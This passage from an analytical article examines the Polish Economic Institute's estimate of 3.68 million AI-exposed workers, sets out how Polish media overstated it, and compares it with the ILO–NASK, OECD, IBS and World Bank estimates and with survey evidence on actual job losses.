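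A higher corporate tax could also work against the Institute's demographic argument. Brollo and colleagues warn that taxing AI investment much more heavily than other assets may slow its adoption and reduce productivity. A general rise in the corporate rate would be milder but would still make many investments less attractive. In a country where fewer than one firm in ten uses AI and the workforce is shrinking, too little automation looks like the more immediate problem. Firms in the Institute's 2025 research did not give job cuts as a reason for adopting AI, although few managers would volunteer that reason in a survey.

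The exposure results can't settle whether the tax is justified, because they don't show how many workers AI will displace. The argument for using the tax to fund training doesn't depend on displacement, but it requires comparing the tax with other ways of raising the money.

### How the press read it

The Institute's English press release contains none of these proposals, which may be why most coverage focused on who is at risk. *The AI revolution on the Polish labour market*, an article on the Polish government's export portal, does cover the French accounts, the Swedish leave, digital skills and monitoring, but not the tax rise. It includes the caveat that AI may only change people's duties, but then describes graduates as the people "most at risk of automation", which goes beyond what the index measures.

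TVP Info, the news site of Polish public television, called the exposed occupations "threatened" and wrote that specialist jobs were the most at risk of being displaced by AI. Read that way, the estimate of 3.68 million exposed workers means that millions of jobs are threatened. TVP Info also wrote in a subheading that most respondents feared AI. In its April 2024 survey, the Institute had asked a narrower question, about AI's effect on several areas, including the number of jobs. For jobs, 33.4% of respondents expected a negative effect, 25.8% expected a positive one and about 40% had no opinion. Only when those without an opinion are excluded were pessimists a majority, at 56%. Respondents were more hopeful about AI's effect on production and inequality. In a separate question, one in five feared that AI could lead to job cuts in the public sector.

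The same article gave the two survey percentages correctly. It also quoted Witczak as saying that nobody yet knows whether AI will mostly complement workers' skills or mostly automate their tasks and reduce employment. Readers who finished the article would have had a fair account of the Institute's view.

A second TVP Info article said that graduates were the most exposed to losing their jobs, but it also quoted Dominika Kaczorowska-Spychalska, a professor at the University of Łódź, who warned against demonising AI. The article's opening claim, that 37% of firms had dismissed someone because of AI, comes from a different survey. That figure is very hard to believe, because Statistics Poland found that only 5.9% of firms used AI in 2024. Far more people fear losing work to AI than have lost it. *Is artificial intelligence (AI) a threat to the labour market?* (Badora, 2026) reports that 2.2%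 of respondents in a May 2026 survey had lost a job or had less work because of AI.

Science in Poland's *Polish Economic Institute finds 3.68 million Poles work in professions most exposed*, a report from the Polish Press Agency, followed the press release closely. However, its first sentence changed the release's meaning by describing the occupations as those "most exposed to the replacement of employees by AI". Witczak's caveat again appeared near the end.

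ReferNet Poland, part of a European network on vocational training, departed furthest from the study. It said the risk was highest in services, sales and administration, where AI can take over routine tasks. In the Institute's results, specialists lead the ranking, though administration and some sales occupations also rank high, and Korgul and colleagues call most of the exposed work non-routine. ReferNet also wrote that people in less vulnerable jobs typically have advanced social and creative skills, but the least exposed groups in the study are mostly labourers, cleaners and machine operators. The mistake may come from the report's literature review, which attributes women's greater exposure to their jobs in services and sales. Careers in Poland, a jobs site, similarly described the work of lawyers and programmers as often repetitive and "ripe for automation".

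In its press release, the Institute made the stronger reading easy. It wrote in the second and third sentences that some tasks "will disappear entirely" and described the top 20 groups as the "most vulnerable". It left out the report's explicit warning against reading the figures as jobs lost and kept only Witczak's milder remark, in the last paragraph. It also gave the two survey percentages without mentioning the 40% who had no opinion, so a journalist who saw only the release could easily conclude that fear was the usual view.

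Some of the press's wording comes from the report itself. Korgul and colleagues write in their introduction that they analyse which occupations are most exposed to automation, although they say in their method section that the index can't show this. In the passage on women, they describe the exposed occupations as *zagrożone* ("threatened"), the word TVP Info used.

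## How the figure compares with later estimates and evidence

Other studies of AI exposure in Poland give different figures from the Institute's, and some rank different occupations as the most exposed. The closest in purpose to the Institute's report is the June 2025 study by the ILO and NASK, which found that 5.08 million jobs, or 30.3% of employment, are exposed to generative AI to some degree.

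### Scoring tasks instead of abilities

KZIS, the Polish classification, lists nearly 30,000 tasks for more than 2,500 occupations. NASK asked 1,640 workers to rate, from 0 to 100, how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own broad occupational group. At least 20 workers rated each of 2,861 tasks. Polish and foreign experts then reviewed 608 of the ratings. An AI model used the human scores to predict scores for the remaining Polish tasks and for the 3,266 tasks in ISCO, the international classification.

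The 30.3% comes from the ISCO scores, which cover 427 occupations. The Labour Force Survey records occupations in less detail, so NASK used Eurostat data to estimate how many people work in each of the 427. The ISCO and KZIS scores have a correlation of 0.92, but the same AI model predicted both, so their agreement is weak evidence that either set is right.

Each occupation gets a mean task score (M) between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation (SD), which measures how much its task scores vary. These two numbers determine whether the occupation falls into one of four "gradients" of exposure or below all of them.

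| Level | Rule | Workers | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | M ≥ 0.6 and M − SD ≥ 0.5 | 0.82 million | 4.9% |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ M < 0.6 | 1.4 million | 8.6% |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ M < 0.5 and M + SD ≥ 0.5 | 1.6 million | 9.6% |
| Gradient 1 | M < 0.4 and M + SD ≥ 0.5 | 1.2 million | 7.3% |
| Minimal or no exposure | the rest | 11.6 million | 69.7% |

An invoice clerk's seven tasks score from 0.65 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of about 0.04, which puts the job well within Gradient 4. A roofer's 15 tasks average 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The two add up to 0.22, far below 0.5, so the job counts as unexposed. In the lower gradients, the spread matters as much as the mean. An occupation with a mean of 0.35 is in Gradient 1 if its standard deviation is 0.20 but outside all four gradients if it is 0.10, because only the job with the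 wider spread is likely to include some tasks that AI could largely take over.

Some individual scores look wrong. The invoice clerk's task of organising the workstation in line with safety and fire rules scores 0.65, although a language model cannot do the physical part of that work. A similar task for roofers scores 0.25. The clerk would be in Gradient 4 even without this task, but such errors could matter for occupations near a threshold.

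The study also covers age, which the Institute's results do not. The table gives the share of workers in Gradients 1 to 4.

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 47.8% | 22.7% |
| 25–34 | 44.0% | 27.0% |
| 35–44 | 43.4% | 25.6% |
| 45–54 | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| 55–64 | 26.1% | 15.6% |

Exposure falls steadily with age among women, while among men it peaks at 25–34. NASK expects the loss of some office occupations to affect the youngest workers most. Like the Institute's results by sex and region, these age differences reflect only which jobs people hold.

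### Counting the time saved

The country note on Poland in the OECD's *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024* (2024) uses a different test from the Institute's. It counts an occupation as exposed if generative AI could help a worker do at least 20% of the tasks in half the time. 27% of Polish workers are exposed by this test, one percentage point above the OECD average. The scores come from the index by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated American task descriptions, so this estimate, like the Institute's, relies on American descriptions of work.

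The threshold is fairly low, because a job counts even if AI makes no difference to four-fifths of its tasks. The OECD also measures time saved, which can mean that each worker produces more or that a firm needs fewer workers.

The OECD's regional results range from 18.5% in Świętokrzyskie to 44.7% in Warsaw, which it counts separately from the rest of Masovian voivodeship. The Institute also found the lowest share in Świętokrzyskie and the highest in Masovian. The OECD reports that exposure is 21.4 percentage points higher in cities than in rural areas, or 2.3 times as high, which implies shares of about 38% and 16%. Across the OECD, the ratio is 1.8.

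The same note supports Korgul and colleagues' view that AI differs from earlier automation. The OECD classed 9.1% of Polish workers as at high risk of automation from technologies available at the end of 2021. That share was only 3% in Warsaw, the region most exposed to generative AI, but reached 13.4% in Greater Poland.

### Measuring what workers do in each country

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) estimated how far jobs differ from American ones in the same occupation for 53 countries, including Poland, in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, a working paper from the Institute for Structural Research (IBS) in Warsaw. Korgul and colleagues did not estimate this difference for Poland.

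Lewandowski and colleagues started from the AIOE and replaced the American occupational descriptions with workers' survey answers. Their main source is PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills that asks people how often their job involves tasks such as reading professional journals, calculating prices, using spreadsheets, programming or working physically for a long time. They chose 18 of these questions and 35 of the 52 abilities in the AIOE.

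The first step uses only American workers. For each ability, a regression finds which survey answers best predict its weight in an occupation (the product of level and importance). The second step applies those coefficients to workers everywhere. The exposure of worker $i$ in occupation $o$ is

$$AIE_{io} = \frac{1}{Y_o}\sum_{j=1}^{35} A_j \hat{w}_{ij}, \qquad \hat{w}_{ij} = \sum_n \hat{\beta}_{jn} Q_i^n$$

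Here $A_j$ is the exposure of ability $j$ from the original index, $Q_i^n$ is the worker's answer to question $n$, $\hat{\beta}_{jn}$ is the American coefficient, and $Y_o$ is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation. An accountant who never uses a spreadsheet or reads a manual will therefore usually score lower than one who does both every day. In the United States, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with the AIOE across broad occupations, so the survey questions are a reasonable substitute for O\*NET.

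Differences in what people do within the same occupation explain 78% of the variation in average exposure between countries, much more than differences in the mix of occupations. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park's *Ekspozycja pracowników na sztuczną inteligencję (SI) a poziom rozwoju gospodarczego*, a Polish summary of an earlier version, attributes only 47% to these task differences, so the estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated. Computer use at work is the strongest single factor in the later version. Both versions find that exposure rises with economic development. The summary gives Poland as an example of a middle-income or newly rich country where exposure is lower than in the United States or Scandinavia.

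This suggests that the Institute's American scores are too high for Polish workers, but not necessarily that 3.68 million is too high. The scores affect the total only by determining which 20 groups rank highest, so the total would not change if every Polish score fell by 0.3.

Lewandowski and colleagues find that exposure differs most between countries for managers, professionals and technicians. For clerks and service workers, exposure varies less with national income until it rises sharply in the very richest countries. American data may therefore overstate the exposure of Polish specialists more than that of Polish clerks. Office support staff, who hold 20th place by a narrow margin, might then belong higher in the ranking.

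The gap with the richest countries may also be closing. Average exposure rose between the early 2010s and the early 2020s in 12 of the 13 high-income countries with suitable data, including Poland, mainly because more people used computers at work. Most of the survey answers predate ChatGPT, so they mainly describe work done without language models.

### Why 22% and 30% are not rival measurements

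The Institute's 22% and the ILO–NASK study's 30% depend on what each study counted as exposure to AI, so they may not cover the same people.

| Estimate | What it scores | Whose description of the work | Cut-off | Result for Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute | Abilities | American | The 20 highest-ranked groups | 22% |
| NASK and the ILO | Tasks | International, with ratings by workers and experts | Mean task score plus one SD of at least 0.5, in effect | 30.3% |
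| OECD | Time saved on tasks | American | 20% of tasks in half the time | 27% |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Abilities, inferred from survey answers | Workers in each country | None | Below the US and Scandinavia |

The Institute would have reported 11% if it had counted 10 groups. NASK would have reported 4.9% if it had counted only Gradient 4, 13.5% for Gradients 3 and 4, and 23% for Gradients 2 to 4. The 23% figure is almost the same as the Institute's share, but only by coincidence.

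If language models became able to do more office tasks, the task scores would rise and more occupations would pass 0.5, but the Institute's total would stay the same.

Much of the work that Gradient 1, the lowest, adds hardly appears in the Institute's list. Service and sales workers hold 881,000 of the 1.2 million jobs in this gradient. Most of their tasks have low scores, though a few do not. The total changes by several percentage points depending on whether "exposed" is defined to include workers such as shop assistants because AI could handle some of their paperwork.

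### Clerks or specialists at the top

All the estimates that compare occupations show much higher exposure in office and professional work than in manual work. The ILO–NASK study's results for women are also close to the Institute's. In the study, 39.1% of women's jobs are exposed, compared with 22.8% of men's, and women hold about 60% of the exposed jobs, compared with 59% in the Institute's top 20. The gap between women and men is widest in Gradient 4, which includes 7.9% of working women (613,000) and 2.3% of working men (204,000).

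The studies differ on which occupations are most exposed. Financial specialists rank first in the Institute's list, and office support staff are last in its top 20. In the ILO–NASK study, clerks are the most exposed group, with 71.2% in Gradients 1 to 4 and 47.2% in Gradient 4, compared with 42.4% and 3.8% of specialists.

The results differ partly because the indices measure different things. A lawyer's job has a high AIOE because it draws on many abilities related to AI, such as reading, reasoning and speaking. The ILO–NASK index measures how much of each task AI could automate, and an occupation falls in Gradient 4 only if its tasks have scores that are both high and similar. Typing, filing and invoicing meet both conditions more easily than legal work does. Specialists are instead the largest group in Gradient 3, with about a million workers.

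The size of the groups also explains part of the difference. "Specialists" in the ILO–NASK results include doctors, nurses and teachers as well as financial analysts, which lowers the average. Only 27 of the 2,539 detailed Polish occupations that NASK scored reached Gradient 4. They include invoice clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders. Actuaries, statisticians, accounting specialists and investment advisers also reached Gradient 4, and they belong to the kinds of work the Institute ranked first and second.

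The difference is still real, as Lewandowski and colleagues began with the same index as the Institute and found clerks to be the most exposed broad group at every level of national income. The clerical result deserves more weight in deciding whom to help first, because an automation score bears more directly on whether AI will replace workers than an index that leaves this open.

The later studies also contradict the Institute's claim that women are more exposed in all groups of occupations. The ILO–NASK study finds that 54.6% of male specialists and 34.5% of female specialists are in exposed occupations, compared with 45.7% of male clerks and 87.7% of female clerks. Lewandowski and colleagues find, across countries, that women are more exposed than men overall but less exposed than men in the same occupation, because men and women do different tasks within it.

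### From exposed jobs to the whole economy

The World Bank has used the ILO's exposure scores to estimate how AI could affect Polish output and employment. Gmyrek, an ILO researcher who also worked on the ILO–NASK index, helped to build the scores into MANAGE, the Bank's model of a whole economy, and describes the method in *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI*. In the model, wages, prices, investment and employment adjust to one another. If AI makes accounting cheaper, for example, firms may employ fewer accountants, but they may also buy more accounting or spend the savings elsewhere. Poland is the first country to which the Bank has applied this version of the model.

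The World Bank's *AI could boost Poland's economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) estimates that AI could raise real GDP by 1.3% to 12.1% by 2035, with productivity gains possible within three years. The result depends on policy and on how quickly firms invest and workers adapt. Money.pl's *AI może dodać Polsce nawet 12 proc. PKB. Pod trzema warunkami* (2026) explains that the percentages are relative to a baseline path, though it gives the year as 2034. The top of the range is more than nine times the bottom, so knowing which jobs are exposed does little to narrow down the size of the economic effect.

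The press article *AI napędzi polską gospodarkę, ale są też koszty* (Nowak, 2026) reports that the 12% scenario also comes with a fall in employment of more than 340,000. That is about 2% of current employment and equal to some 7% of the jobs in Gradients 1 to 4. It is also about a sixth of the 2.1 million workers the Institute expects Poland to lose to ageing by 2035. The article's headline says that this many people may lose their jobs, but employment can also fall because firms do not replace people who retire.

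### What has happened to jobs so far

When NASK surveyed 2,168 workers in Poland in December 2024, only 9.4% said their employer had introduced generative AI, and 44.5% said there were no plans to do so. Yet 46.3% had tried it at work at least once, according to the study's supplement.

Workers' expectations matched the exposure index fairly well. In the most exposed occupations, 29% expected generative AI to harm their position in the labour market, compared with 14% in unexposed ones. This shows that people in exposed jobs recognise the risk or have read about it, but it doesn't show that the harm has begun.

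*Czy sztuczna inteligencja (AI) jest zagrożeniem dla rynku pracy?* (Badora, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey by the polling institute CBOS, in which 2.2% of 1,041 adults said they had lost a job or had less work because of AI. In response to another question, 3.1% said this had happened to a relative or close friend. CBOS converts the 2.2% into 669,000 people, but it represents only about 23 respondents, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 400,000 to a million. The question also combines dismissal with having fewer commissions, so a freelance translator who lost one client counts the same as a clerk who lost a job. Respondents also may not know whether AI was the true reason.

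About nine of the 148 respondents aged 25–34 (6%) reported losing work, a rate too far above that of everyone else to be easily explained by chance. Almost nobody aged 35–44 did, although the ILO–NASK study finds nearly the same exposure in the two age groups, so exposure alone can't explain the difference. People in their late twenties are more likely to hold junior posts, and the Institute's 2025 research on firms found that companies were cutting back on these posts.

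Everyone who reported losing work had secondary or higher education, which fits all the exposure estimates. The rate was 6% among office workers and 3% among managers and specialists with degrees, but each figure represents only four or five people, too few to tell which group has been affected more.

More people fear losing work to AI than have lost it, though only a minority do. Badora reports that in the CBOS survey, 7% of adults expected to lose a job or have less work soon because of AI, while 91% did not. The share expecting this was 18% among office workers and 8% among managers and specialists with degrees. In NASK's survey, 24.5% of women and 21.5% of men feared losing their jobs. The two surveys used different questions, and a quarter of the CBOS sample was 65 or older, most of whom did not have jobs.

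Surveys of this kind miss people whom firms never hired. A graduate who cannot find a first job has not lost one, and may not know that AI played a part. Job advertisements could help to reveal this, but PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) uses them to measure demand for AI skills. The share of Polish advertisements listing such skills rose in 2025 in every sector except health care, where it fell slightly. A firm can advertise for more AI specialists while hiring fewer junior accountants, so this increase is compatible with either better or worse prospects for young people in exposed occupations.
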